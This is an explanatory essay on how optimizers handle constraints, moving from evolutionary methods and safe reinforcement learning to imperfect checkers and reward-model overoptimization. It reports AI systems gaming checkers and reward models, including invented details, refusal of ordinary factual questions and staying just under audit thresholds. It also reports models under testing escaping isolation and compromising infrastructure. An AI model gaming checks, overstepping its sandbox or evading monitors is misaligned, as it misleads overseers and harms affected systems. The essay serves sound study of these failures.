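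Once the search has a feasible parent, the share of feasible points nearby matters more. Suppose the parent is at a corner where k limits meet at right angles, and a mutation is equally likely to move it in either direction across each limit. The new candidate satisfies each limit with probability one half, independently of the others, so it satisfies all of them with probability 2⁻ᵏ. That is 1 in 1,024 for k = 10 and about one in a million for k = 20. A faster computer can test more candidates in the same time, but each additional limit doubles the average number needed to find a feasible one.

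Smaller mutations are more likely to be feasible if the parent is slightly inside the corner. If the parent is one standard deviation from each of ten limits, about 18 percent of normally distributed mutations are feasible. Halving the size of the mutations raises this to 79 percent. A search that rejects violations can therefore get many more feasible candidates by taking smaller steps, even when it should be moving faster.

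Michalewicz, in *A Survey of Constraint Handling Techniques in Evolutionary Computation Methods*, writes that rejection may work reasonably well when the feasible set is convex and a reasonable part of the search space. It can't handle exact equalities, because the points that satisfy them make up a zero share of the space. On five test problems where at most 0.5 percent of the space was feasible, rejection did worse than the other methods in his survey, even though it started from a feasible population. Rahimi and colleagues also say that rejection leads to many evaluations and a low success rate.

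Michalewicz also describes a method by Schoenauer and Xanthakis that introduces rejection gradually. The search first reduces violations of one constraint until a set percentage of the population satisfies it. It then works on the next constraint, discarding any candidate that breaks an earlier one. It optimizes the objective only after it has dealt with the last constraint, and from then on it rejects every violation. The method performed reasonably except where the feasible set was too small, and its results depended on the order of the constraints.

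### Why evolution strategies stall near a limit

Evolution strategies adjust the size of their mutations during the search, and rejection can mislead that adjustment. *Analysis of a Repair Mechanism for the (1, λ)-ES* (Arnold, 2011) examines this on a simple problem in which the objective improves steadily in one direction and a single straight constraint boundary blocks the way. The search can always improve by moving along the boundary, so it should never stop.

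How much the optimizer gains by sliding along the limit depends on the angle between the direction of fastest improvement and the direction straight across the limit. If this angle is small, most of the improvement lies across the limit, so moving along it gains little.

An old rule shrinks the mutation steps when fewer than a fifth of mutations succeed. For a parent on the limit, the mutations that are both feasible and better fill a wedge as wide as the angle. At 10 degrees, the wedge covers 10/360 of all directions, so only 1 mutation in 36 succeeds. The rule then shrinks the steps until the limit is far enough away, relative to the step size, for a fifth of mutations to succeed. As the search approaches the limit again, the steps shrink further. Arnold credits Hans-Paul Schwefel with pointing out this failure.

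Cumulative step-size adaptation, which the popular CMA-ES algorithm uses, fails for a different reason. It keeps a record of recent steps, called the search path, in which older steps count for less. If the steps keep pointing the same way, the path is long and the algorithm increases the step size. If they cancel out, the path is short and the algorithm reduces it.

With two variables, unrelated steps give the path an average squared length of 2, in units of the step size, with each variable contributing 1. If the strategy redraws infeasible offspring and the angle is tiny, movement along the limit is almost random and still contributes about 1. Movement across the limit contributes almost nothing, because selection keeps the search close to the limit. The total is about 1 instead of 2, so the algorithm reduces the step size.

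With a memory parameter of 0.4 and a damping constant of 1, Arnold's formula implies that in this extreme case the steps shrink by nearly 10 percent per generation. Progress per generation shrinks in proportion, so all later generations together gain only about ten times as much as the current one, and the search settles at a point where it could still have improved.

A longer memory lets the strategy cope with smaller angles, but at every setting, redrawing still makes the steps collapse at some angle. Moving infeasible offspring onto the limit instead of redrawing them avoids this at suitable settings, however small the angle. Arnold analyzes only one parent and one straight limit, and he approximates the search's distance from the limit by its average. Still, a strategy that fails on such a simple problem is unlikely to be reliable on harder ones.

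### Redrawing compared with the worst score

The simplest constraints are upper and lower bounds on each variable. *Quantifying the Impact of Boundary Constraint Handling Methods on Differential Evolution* (Boks, Kononova and Wang, 2021) tested 13 ways of enforcing them. It combined each with 28 versions of differential evolution and ran each of the resulting 364 algorithms 100 times on each of 24 functions with 30 variables.

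Three of the 13 methods are forms of rejection. The first redraws an infeasible mutation up to 100 times, then moves any value still out of bounds onto the bound. The second replaces the infeasible mutation with a copy of the candidate that was mutated. The third gives infeasible candidates the worst possible score. The table shows how often each method ranked first among the 13, including ties.

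| Type of function | Redraw | Copy | Worst score | The other ten methods together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each variable can be optimized separately | 6 | 1 | 10 | 13 |
| Low or moderate condition number | 8 | 12 | 1 | 9 |
| High condition number, one optimum | 10 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| Many local optima, clear overall pattern | 12 | 4 | 0 | 15 |
| Many local optima, weak overall pattern | 2 | 1 | 0 | 31 |
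| Total | 38 | 24 | 11 | 82 |

Redrawing ranked first most often, while assigning the worst score did well almost only on functions whose variables can be optimized separately. A likely reason is that a successful redraw gives the search a new feasible candidate, while the worst score leaves the parent in place. Redrawing also took little time in this experiment, because checking a candidate only required comparing numbers with bounds, and redraws did not count toward the budget of 300,000 function evaluations. If checking a constraint required a slow simulation, each redraw could take as long as a function evaluation.

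No method was best throughout. Copying was often the worst on the first group of functions but did well on the second. Results also depended on the type of crossover. Boks and colleagues suggest starting with copying when using exponential crossover, which takes consecutive variables from the mutation, and with redrawing when using binomial crossover, which selects each variable separately.

Even the best-performing algorithms sometimes had to correct as many as 93 percent of their candidates. With 30 variables, if each independently has an 8.5 percent chance of leaving its range, 93 percent of candidates break at least one bound. On one function, which has its optimum on the boundary, many of the algorithms corrected more than 90 percent of their candidates.

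### Masks and penalties as the number of actions grows

Huang and Ontañón compared masking with fixed penalties in a simple strategy game. The task was to harvest resources and return them to a base, for a full score of 40. At each step, the learner had to choose a square containing a unit to command. Usually only two squares were valid, so larger maps had many more invalid choices. The penalty for an invalid action was 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1. The table gives average scores over four training runs and, for penalties, shows only the best of the four on each map.

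| Map | Chance that a random square is valid | Best penalty | Mask | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 12.5% | 40 | 40 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 2% | 0.5 | 40 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.8% | 1 | 40 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.35% | 0.5 | 40 | 17.4 |

On the three larger maps, the penalized learners almost never harvested anything. Most of those with a nonzero penalty learned to avoid invalid squares but didn't learn the task. A penalty of 1 seems to have discouraged them from exploring at all. Learners with the mask found their first reward within 0.1 percent of the training time on every map, while penalized learners took between 1.6 and 3.4 percent on the 10 × 10 map.

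Huang and Ontañón also tested a variant that used the mask to choose actions but ignored it when calculating the gradient. On the largest map, this variant needed 49 percent of the training time to reach a score of 40, compared with 18 percent for ordinary masking, and its policy changed much more sharply between updates.

This 2020 experiment tests only one kind of difficulty. Invalid actions had no benefit in the game, so the learner had no reason to choose them once it had learned the rules. The penalties failed because they made exploration harder, not because violations were worth the penalty. A mask also depends on a complete list of forbidden actions. Huang and Ontañón masked only the choice of units and targets, so their learner could still give a valid unit an impossible order.

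### An override with no recorded violations

In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) tested an override on tasks where breaking the limit could increase the reward. Their learners balanced a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane. At each decision, a learner chose an action and how long to hold it. Longer intervals earned more reward because they reduced communication, but they also gave the system more time to tip over.

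Before each action, a simple model predicted the angle at the next decision. If the prediction exceeded a limit, about 9.6 degrees for the drone, the override substituted an action from a standard controller and held it for the shortest allowed time. Another learner used the same prediction but was only penalized, with an adaptive multiplier on the penalty. The table gives averages over three training runs. "Best" is the version of the policy that earned the most reward per step during training.

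| Task | Steps over the limit, multiplier, best | Steps over the limit, multiplier, final | Steps over the limit, override | Steps with an override, best | Steps with an override, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 8.0% | 43.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Pole on a cart | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 0.04% | 11.6% |
| Drone | 35.4% | 59.4% | 0% | 2.0% | 12.2% |

The override didn't make the learners more cautious. On the drone task, the best policy with an override held its actions for 0.28 seconds on average, compared with 0.19 seconds for the multiplier. Haroon and colleagues suggest that a learner can hold its actions for longer when the override catches its mistakes, while a penalty makes it more cautious.

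They describe the zeros as true "by construction", but this depends on several assumptions. The prediction uses a linear model that is accurate only near the balanced position. It checks the angle only at the next decision, not in between. The substitute controller must also have enough motor power to make its correction.

Even with a perfect linear model, Haroon and colleagues' proof doesn't guarantee zero violations. It shows that a weighted sum of squared deviations can't increase while the substitute controller acts, but one deviation can grow as others shrink. Suppose the angle is 5 and the rate of turn is 12, in units that give them equal weight. The sum of squares is 169, and it can fall to 160 while the angle rises to 12 and the rate of turn falls to 4. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge this gap and point to the safety they observed in their tests. The construction guarantees only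 that the override replaces every action predicted to break the limit.

The comparison also favors the override somewhat, because Haroon and colleagues set the reward for long intervals to values at or near the best for the learner with the override, then used the same values for the multiplier. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) warn about such differences in tuning in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. When they tried to replicate studies of safe reinforcement learning, they found that some researchers had tuned only their own method or had given it easier starting positions. Almost all the claimed improvements disappeared when they corrected these differences.

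Haroon and colleagues also tested a more complex drone that moves in three dimensions, using a different learning algorithm. Neither the override nor the multiplier had any violations, so the 35 percent on the simpler drone is not a typical rate for multipliers. The override never had to act in the main tests, so its record there doesn't show that it can prevent violations. The proof doesn't apply to this drone, because errors can grow when the substitute controller holds an action for even the shortest allowed time.

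### Taking the override away

A policy trained with an override may be unsafe without it. Suppose a cart has a speed limiter set to 5 meters per second, and the policy earns more reward for going faster. Proposals of 5 and 9 both result in a speed of 5 and earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor 5 over 9. If the limiter is removed, the cart may go at 9.

The action that the learner records affects this. On-policy algorithms improve a policy using its own current choices, so they must record the proposed action, as *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) explains. Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions chosen in other ways, so they can record the replacement action instead and treat the override as an expert to learn from. In the cart example, the learner would then record 5 instead of 9.

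Hamilton and colleagues tested for dependence directly by training 880 agents with different types of override, learning algorithms and random seeds, then testing each agent with the override on and off. They concluded that training with an override always carries a risk of dependence. Some agents became dependent and others didn't, sometimes because of the random seed alone. One successful test without the override is therefore weak evidence that another training run would produce a safe policy.

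Huang and Ontañón's learners kept some of their skill when the mask was removed, and still did far better than the penalized learners on the larger maps. But on the 24 × 24 map their average score fell from 40 to 17.4, and they chose an invalid square about 150 times in a game of at most 200 steps. An invalid choice only wasted a turn in that game, but a robot that made as many forbidden movements could do serious damage.

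*Safety Filtering While Training* points out that dependence on the filter is harmless as long as the filter stays in place. An operator who plans to keep it still needs to know how often it acts, since a broken sensor or an inaccurate model could disable it.

*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) recommends logging proposed and executed actions separately, because frequent corrections can conceal an unsafe policy. In the experiment by Haroon and colleagues, the final drone policies never exceeded the limit, but the override acted in 12 percent of steps. That figure doesn't predict how many violations would occur without the override, because one uncorrected action can take the drone into a situation that never occurred in training, where the policy's next actions may be worse.

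### Rejecting training tasks

Rejection can also filter the tasks a learner practices on. A program that generates tasks produces some that are too easy to teach anything and others that are too hard. A minimal criterion removes both by requiring a task's difficulty to fall between two thresholds.

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) used outright rejection in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, which trains simulated two-legged robots on obstacle courses. The program creates new courses by changing features of existing ones, such as the width of gaps or the height of stumps. It then tests an existing policy on each new course and discards the course if the score is below 50 or above 300. A robot solves a course by reaching the end with a score of at least 230, so the accepted range includes some courses it can already solve.

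POET ranks courses within that range by how much they differ from those it has already generated, not by how close their scores are to the middle, so the scores of accepted courses can cluster anywhere between 50 and 300. Because the scores come from the current policies, the same two thresholds admit harder courses as the robots improve.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu et al., 2025) applies a similar rule to language models. One copy of a model writes math questions, and another answers each question ten times. The system keeps a question for training only if between three and seven of the answers match the most common one. It uses agreement to estimate difficulty because nobody supplies the correct answers.

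Unlike POET, R-Zero also rewards the question writer for staying near the middle of the range. If a share p of the answers agree, the main part of the reward is

1 − 2·|p − 0.5|.

This equals 1 when five answers agree and 0.6 when three or seven do. Because the reward is highest at five, a better writer moves away from both thresholds. If harder questions earned a higher reward instead, the accepted questions with the highest reward would be at the threshold of three, and a better writer would get closer to it.

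## When the check is imperfect and the search grows stronger

Outright rejection, masks and overrides keep out only the violations that the checker detects, so they depend on how well the checker matches the intended rule. Sometimes the match is exact, as when a schedule may give no worker more than 40 hours a week and a program can add up the hours. The program then rejects every schedule with a 41-hour week, whether the search tries ten schedules or a billion.

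Other checkers test only part of the rule. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of such gaps from researchers in evolutionary computation. In one, a system called GenProg was evolving a repair for a faulty sorting program. The tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order, so GenProg made the program return an empty list, which counts as sorted.

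A checker may also test a rule only at selected points. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary system in which a language model rewrites programs, to 67 mathematical problems. They describe a "cheating phenomenon" that occurs when the checker tests a global constraint only at separate points. Suppose a function must never be negative and the checker tests it at every multiple of 0.001. The function cos(2,000πx) passes because it equals 1 at all of those points, even though it equals −1 halfway between them.

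Nobody can write a complete rule for a requirement such as "be helpful", so developers often train a neural network on human judgments and use its predictions as the check. The network makes some mistakes on ordinary candidates and may make more on candidates unlike those in its training data.

### How a rare error comes to decide the result

Suppose 1 percent of candidates are valuable violators, which break the rule and score higher than any candidate that keeps it. The checker passes 1 in 1,000 of them and makes no other mistakes. A random candidate is then an accepted violator with probability 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000. If the search draws N candidates independently, at least one violator gets through with probability

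1 − (1 − 0.00001)ᴺ.

| Candidates | Checker passes 1 violator in 1,000 | Checker passes 1 violator in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | more than 99.99% | 1% |
| 100,000,000 | practically 100% | 63% |

Because violators score highest, these are also the chances that the winner is a violator. A team that tests the system with 1,000 candidates will get a winner that follows the rules 99 times out of 100. With 1,000,000 candidates, a violator wins almost every time, although the checker's error rate hasn't changed.

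The problem comes from picking the best accepted candidate. If the search picked an accepted candidate at random, the chance of a violator would be about 1 in 99,000, however many candidates it drew. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives formulas for both kinds of selection in systems that generate many answers and submit one. If the checker accepts a share s of all answers, and a share a are both accepted and correct, a random choice among the accepted answers is correct with probability

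(a/s)·(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

This rises towards a/s, the share of accepted answers that are correct. If the system submits the highest-scoring answer instead, its success rate approaches the share of correct answers among those with the highest scores, which is zero in the example with valuable violators.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had already shown that repeated sampling can reach only a limited accuracy, whatever the computing budget, because some wrong answers pass the check. When they assigned such answers a negative value, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

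### Errors that cluster

The calculation assumes that each candidate is an independent draw with the same 1 in 100,000 chance of being an accepted violator. An adaptive search breaks this assumption because it returns to checker errors it has already found. Random search needs 100,000 candidates on average to find the first accepted violator and another 100,000 to find the next. An evolutionary search makes the first accepted violator a parent because it has the best score. If half of its offspring keep the feature that got it past the checker, the search needs an average of two offspring to find the next one, and violators can soon make up most of the population.

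Even the first error in a checker can be easier to find if the checker returns a suspicion score instead of a yes or no. The search can then favor candidates with lower scores and approach the error step by step.

Dependence between errors can also make a violator less likely to get through. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 checkers are perfect and the remaining one passes every violator. The average error rate is still 1 in 1,000, but a search with a million random candidates has only a 0.1 percent chance of getting a violator through. The user can't tell from the average whether a particular checker is the defective one.

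A second checker helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first's. Two independent checkers that each pass 1 violator in 1,000 would together pass 1 in 1,000,000. But Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of math problems fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges. A wrong answer that is plausible to one judge tends to be plausible to the others.

Adding judges to a majority vote can even make the accepted answers less reliable. Suppose each judge has a 90 percent chance of accepting any correct answer, an 80 percent chance of accepting any of the most plausible fifth of wrong answers, and no chance of accepting the rest. A single judge accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 16 percent of wrong ones. A very large panel accepts nearly all correct answers and 20 percent of wrong ones. The panel accepts a quarter more wrong answers but only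 a ninth more correct ones, so a larger share of the answers it accepts is wrong. Iyengar found that real judges met this condition on the math problems but not on a set of science questions.

An error rate measured with one search may not hold for a stronger one. On three programming benchmarks, Iyengar confirmed an earlier finding that tests accept a larger share of wrong programs when a more capable model writes the programs. The rate of 1 in 1,000 in the example could therefore rise as the search improves, even if the number of candidates stays the same.

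### A penalty based on the same checker

Replacing rejection with a penalty doesn't help with violations that the checker misses. The measured violation is zero, so the penalty is zero however large its coefficient. An adjusting multiplier doesn't help either, because it stays the same or falls as long as the checker finds no violation.

A penalty can also fail on violations that the checker catches, if the gain from the violation is larger than the penalty. In the example, 1 percent of candidates are valuable violators, so a search that draws 100 candidates has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one. With rejection, the search must draw 100,000 candidates to have the same chance of accepting a violator. If the penalty is larger than any gain the search can find, the two methods fail equally often.

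When the checker wrongly flags a good candidate, a penalty works better than rejection, because the candidate can still win if it is good enough to outweigh the penalty, whereas rejection always discards it. In training, however, penalizing behavior that a monitor detects can teach the model to avoid detection rather than stop the behavior.

### Over-optimization of a learned score

The most extensive evidence on imperfect checkers concerns reward models, which are neural networks trained on pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. Developers then train a language model to produce answers that score highly. A reward model scores answers rather than judging whether they follow a rule, but in both cases the signal guiding the search doesn't fully match what people want.

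Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as the search gets stronger. Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its score as the true quality of an answer. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of the pairs to train smaller reward models. They then optimized against the smaller models with best-of-n selection, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, and with reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself.

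With both methods, the true score first rose and then fell while the smaller model's score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues measured the strength of optimization by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of answers before and after:

D = Σ p(y)·ln(p(y)/p₀(y)).

Here p₀(y) is the original probability of answer y and p(y) is the new one. If a model used to give an answer once in 1,000 times and now always gives it, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. Best-of-n selection has a divergence of about ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers and 10 nats for 60,000.

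With d for the square root of the divergence, the gain in true score closely followed these formulas:

- best-of-n selection: d·(α − β·d)
- reinforcement learning: d·(α − β·ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-n selection, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

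Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the true score to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better, which can be true of ordinary answers but not of extremely long ones. Random noise in the reward model doesn't explain the fall. If the reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, the true score rises on average by half as much as the reward model's score, and never falls.

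In one comparison by Gao and colleagues, a more capable language model did not exploit the reward model noticeably more than a less capable one. The model with 6 billion parameters reached its highest true score at nearly the same divergence from its starting point as the one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between the reward model's score and the true score was almost the same. The researchers compared only these two sizes, and they caution that none of their models was capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

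### What a divergence penalty limits

Because reward models are more reliable on familiar answers, developers often subtract a charge for divergence:

maximize E[score] − c·D.

The penalty discourages the language model from moving far from its original behavior. In the reinforcement-learning experiments by Gao and colleagues, it had about the same effect as stopping training early. At any given divergence from the original model, the true score was the same with or without the penalty, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

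The penalty depends on how much the probabilities change, not on how wrong the reward model is. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this can make the penalty useless when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as the error gets larger. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

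Suppose a worthless answer gets a score of t by mistake, and the trained model gives such answers with probability 10/t. This raises its average score by about 10, however large t is. The trained model's divergence from the original depends on how often the original gave such answers. In the table, that probability is 1/t³ with a heavy tail and e⁻ᵗ with a light one.

| Mistaken score, t | How often the trained model gives such an answer | Divergence with a heavy tail | Divergence with a light tail |
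|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

With the heavy tail, the model can gain the same extra score with ever smaller divergence by choosing answers whose scores are more inflated and giving them less often. Its other answers stay the same, so their true quality doesn't improve. With the light tail, the extra score always requires a divergence of about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, lowering the penalty on divergence towards zero raises true quality without limit.

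The reward models tested in the paper appeared to have light tails. The paper also reports a search for text sequences that one reward model scored highly. Giving the best of these in 1 percent of answers would have taken about 13 nats and raised the average score by only about 0.02. But according to the paper, independence probably fails in practice, so light tails alone don't guarantee a good result.

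A limit on divergence is also little help when the error concerns something the model already does often. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this with a model that has only five possible outputs, so every value can be calculated exactly. With a score that overrates rare, poor outputs, true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.67 as optimization strengthens and then falls to 0.40. With another score, whose largest error is on an already common output, a search restricted to small adjustments ends with a true reward of 0.04, while the mistaken score is 0.87.

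### Measurements from 2026

The rise and fall also occurs with checkers that use written criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained language models to satisfy rubrics (lists of points a good answer should cover) and tested them on different tasks. On medical questions, the true score peaked at 31.2 percent after about 240 training steps, then declined while the training score kept rising to 72 percent. On science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Some gap between the two scores is unsurprising because the questions differed, but that doesn't explain why further training lowered the true score.

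Accuracy can start to fall after very little measured change in the model. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions and logged a divergence of about 0.001 after 15 steps and 0.007 after 45. Over those 30 steps, the training score rose while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 percent. That sample is small, but on the final test of 320 questions, training turned 141 right answers into wrong ones and only 4 wrong answers into right ones. The trained model's answers contained more citations and legal jargon and were 86 words longer on average.

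True quality doesn't always fall under strong optimization. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and used two larger reward models to measure true quality. It rose and then leveled off, while the training score kept rising. By the end, 41 to 66 percent of the gain in the training score had no matching gain in true quality. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the divergence penalty. When they weakened the penalty in an exploratory run, true quality fell slightly after peaking.

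The models learned different behaviors depending on their reward model's errors. One reward model gave higher scores to confident details than to honest uncertainty. Models trained on it invented details in 97 to 100 percent of cases when asked about studies, laws and companies that didn't exist. Models trained on another reward model left 67 to 98 percent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

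Wang and colleagues also tested whether occasionally using a better checker could deter this. During training, they audited some answers at random, replaced the training score with the true score, and fined the model if the training score had been much higher. They held the product of the audit rate and the fine constant, so a 2 percent chance of a fine of 50 per unit carried the same expected penalty as a 20 percent chance of a fine of 5. When training included no audits, other language models judged the trained model's answers better than the original's in 66.6 percent of comparisons. Rare, severe audits raised this to only 67.2 percent, while frequent, mild ones raised it to 71.4 percent. The rare audits seem to have helped less partly because a few huge fines dominated the training updates.

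They also tried targeted audits, which checked an answer whenever one reward model's score for it exceeded another's by more than a set threshold. They found 3.7 percent more answers than expected just below that threshold. This would be consistent with a model learning to stay barely within the rule, as optimizers do with any limit that lowers their score, but the difference from random audits was not statistically certain.

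### Simulators and test environments

In engineering, the checker is often a simulator, and a search can exploit its errors without any learned score. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment by Robert Feldt, who evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The search found solutions with near-perfect scores almost at once. They applied so much force that the number no longer fit in the computer's memory and rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded no stress on the aircraft or pilot, although the same force would have been disastrous in a real landing.

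Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved simulated robots made of soft cells. To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with very few cells, whose lowest parts sank into the ground between steps. The simulator pushed these parts back up, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate across the floor. The researchers stopped this by raising the minimum size, increasing the damping on contact with the ground and changing how the simulator chose its time steps.

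The braking simulator was wrong only for extremely large forces, and the robot simulator only for unusually small bodies. Tests on ordinary designs would have missed both errors, but selection favored the designs that triggered them.

A boundary around the search also depends on how well it is implemented. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal cybersecurity tests got past controls that were meant to isolate them from the internet whatever they did. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. Two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, analyzed the incident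 at OpenAI's request, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that their analysis covered only July 7 to 13.

### Better checkers and exact ones

A checker can withstand a stronger search if it improves fast enough. In the example with valuable violators, the chance of a bad winner stays near 1 percent if the share of violators that pass falls as fast as the number of candidates rises. With a thousand candidates, the checker must pass no more than 1 violator in 1,000, and with a million, no more than 1 in 1,000,000.

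Learned checkers get better with more data. Wang and colleagues used reward models trained on different amounts of data to pick the highest-scoring of 64 answers. With 5,000 training pairs, 42 percent of the gain in score had no matching gain in true quality. With 80,000 pairs, the share fell to 17 percent. This large improvement took sixteen times as much data, and the strength of the search stayed the same.

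Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how data and search strength combine. In their model, the largest achievable gain in true score is roughly proportional to

√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted divergence. Once K exceeds ln M, further search adds nothing unless the data grows as well. Doubling the useful divergence means squaring the number of comparisons, for instance from 1,000 to 1,000,000. The researchers trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and selected the best of up to 8,192 answers, and the highest true scores followed the predicted dependence on data closely. The formula assumes that the comparisons reflect true quality, so it doesn't cover a requirement that the people labeling the data overlooked.

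Developers can also retrain the reward model on new answers during the search, so that it learns from the cases it gets wrong. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds β·d·ln k to the true score, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise concludes that retraining slows over-optimization but helps less with each round.

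Repairing a simulator has similarly mixed results. Cheney's changes made the robots' movement more realistic. But when William Punch searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the search put all the atoms at the same point. His physicist collaborators corrected their model, and the next search's result violated a different physical law. Lehman and colleagues report that the physicists then ended the collaboration.

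The strongest counterexample is a rule that a program can verify exactly. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) describes a problem in which AlphaEvolve proposes the centers of circles and a checker computes the radius they allow. If the checker is correct, the program that proposes the centers can use any method. A stronger search finds larger circles but can't get a false radius accepted.

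Exact checking can extend to proofs. Georgiev and colleagues describe a problem for which AlphaEvolve found a general construction and another AI system proved it correct. A third system translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. Trying more proofs doesn't make a false one more likely to pass, unless Lean has an error that the search can find.

An exact check still covers only what someone has specified. Lean verifies a proof of the statement it receives, but a mathematician has to confirm that the statement is the intended one. The schedule's 40-hour limit has the same weakness if its purpose is to prevent exhaustion. The program adds up the hours correctly, but it would accept a schedule that puts all 40 into three days.

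## Margins, built-in constraints and limits on the search

When a checker is imperfect or the real product varies, the designer can make the search meet a stricter limit than the actual requirement. The difference between the two is the safety margin. Other approaches limit which candidates the search can represent or how much it can optimize.

### How wide a margin to leave

With bending stress as the only constraint, the cheapest beam 8 inches high is 0.2625 inches thick, which puts the stress exactly at its limit. If a designer orders that thickness and real bars vary symmetrically around it, half of them will be too thin. Suppose the variation is normal, with a standard deviation s of 0.002 inches. Adding a margin of 2.33s, for an ordered thickness of 0.2672 inches, leaves 1 bar in 100 too thin and costs 1.8 percent more. A margin of 3.09s leaves 1 bar in 1,000 too thin and costs 2.4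 percent more than no margin.

A chance constraint states this kind of requirement directly:

P(g(x, ξ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − α,

where ξ stands for everything random and α is the permitted probability of a violation. If the randomness only adds normal noise with standard deviation s to g, the chance constraint for α = 1 percent is the same as g(x) + 2.33s ≤ 0, an ordinary constraint that any of the earlier methods can enforce.

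Reliability-based design sets a margin for products whose load and strength both vary. If the stress in a beam has a standard deviation of 900 psi and the strength of the steel varies independently with a standard deviation of 1,200 psi, the difference between strength and stress has a standard deviation of √(900² + 1,200²) = 1,500 psi. For a 1 percent chance of failure, the average strength must exceed the average stress by 2.33 × 1,500, or about 3,500 psi. Separate margins of 2.33 standard deviations for load and strength would add up to about 4,900 psi and make the beam needlessly heavy.

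Every active constraint adds a chance of failure. If a design has ten independent constraints and a 1 percent chance of violating each, it has a 9.6 percent chance of violating at least one. To bring the total back to 1 percent, each constraint must have a margin of about 3.09 standard deviations.

These calculations assume that the error in the chosen design is typical. But if a simulator estimates the stress, a search over many designs favors those whose stress the simulator underestimates, because they look better than they are. The table shows how wide the margin must be to hold the chance that at least one candidate's error exceeds it to 1 percent, if the errors are independent and normally distributed.

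| Candidates compared | Margin needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33s |
| 1,000 | 4.26s |
| 1,000,000 | 5.61s |

The margin grows slowly because very large errors are rare in a normal distribution, but simulator errors often don't follow one. In Feldt's aircraft-braking simulation, the error was as large as the force itself, so no margin based on ordinary variation would have covered it.

### Projection and repair

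Some methods turn every infeasible candidate into a feasible one, so the search never has to compare feasible candidates with infeasible ones. Projection replaces an infeasible candidate with the nearest feasible one. If the problem is to minimize (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1, projection moves x = 1.5 to x = 1. This is easy when the constraints are simple bounds, but for a complicated feasible set, finding the nearest point is itself an optimization problem. Ramirez and colleagues therefore recommend projection only where it takes little computation.

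Projection is one of many kinds of repair, and Boks and colleagues included several others in their tests of 13 ways to enforce bounds. Suppose a variable must lie between 0 and 1. A mutation sets it to 1.3, and the existing candidate that the mutated one may replace has a value of 0.8.

| Repair | New value | Times ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Projection onto the bound | 1 | 2 |
| Reflection off the bound | 0.7 | 11 |
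| Wrapping around to the other side | 0.3 | 7 |
| Midpoint between the bound and the existing value | 0.9 | 13 |
| New random value | Anywhere from 0 to 1 | 9 |

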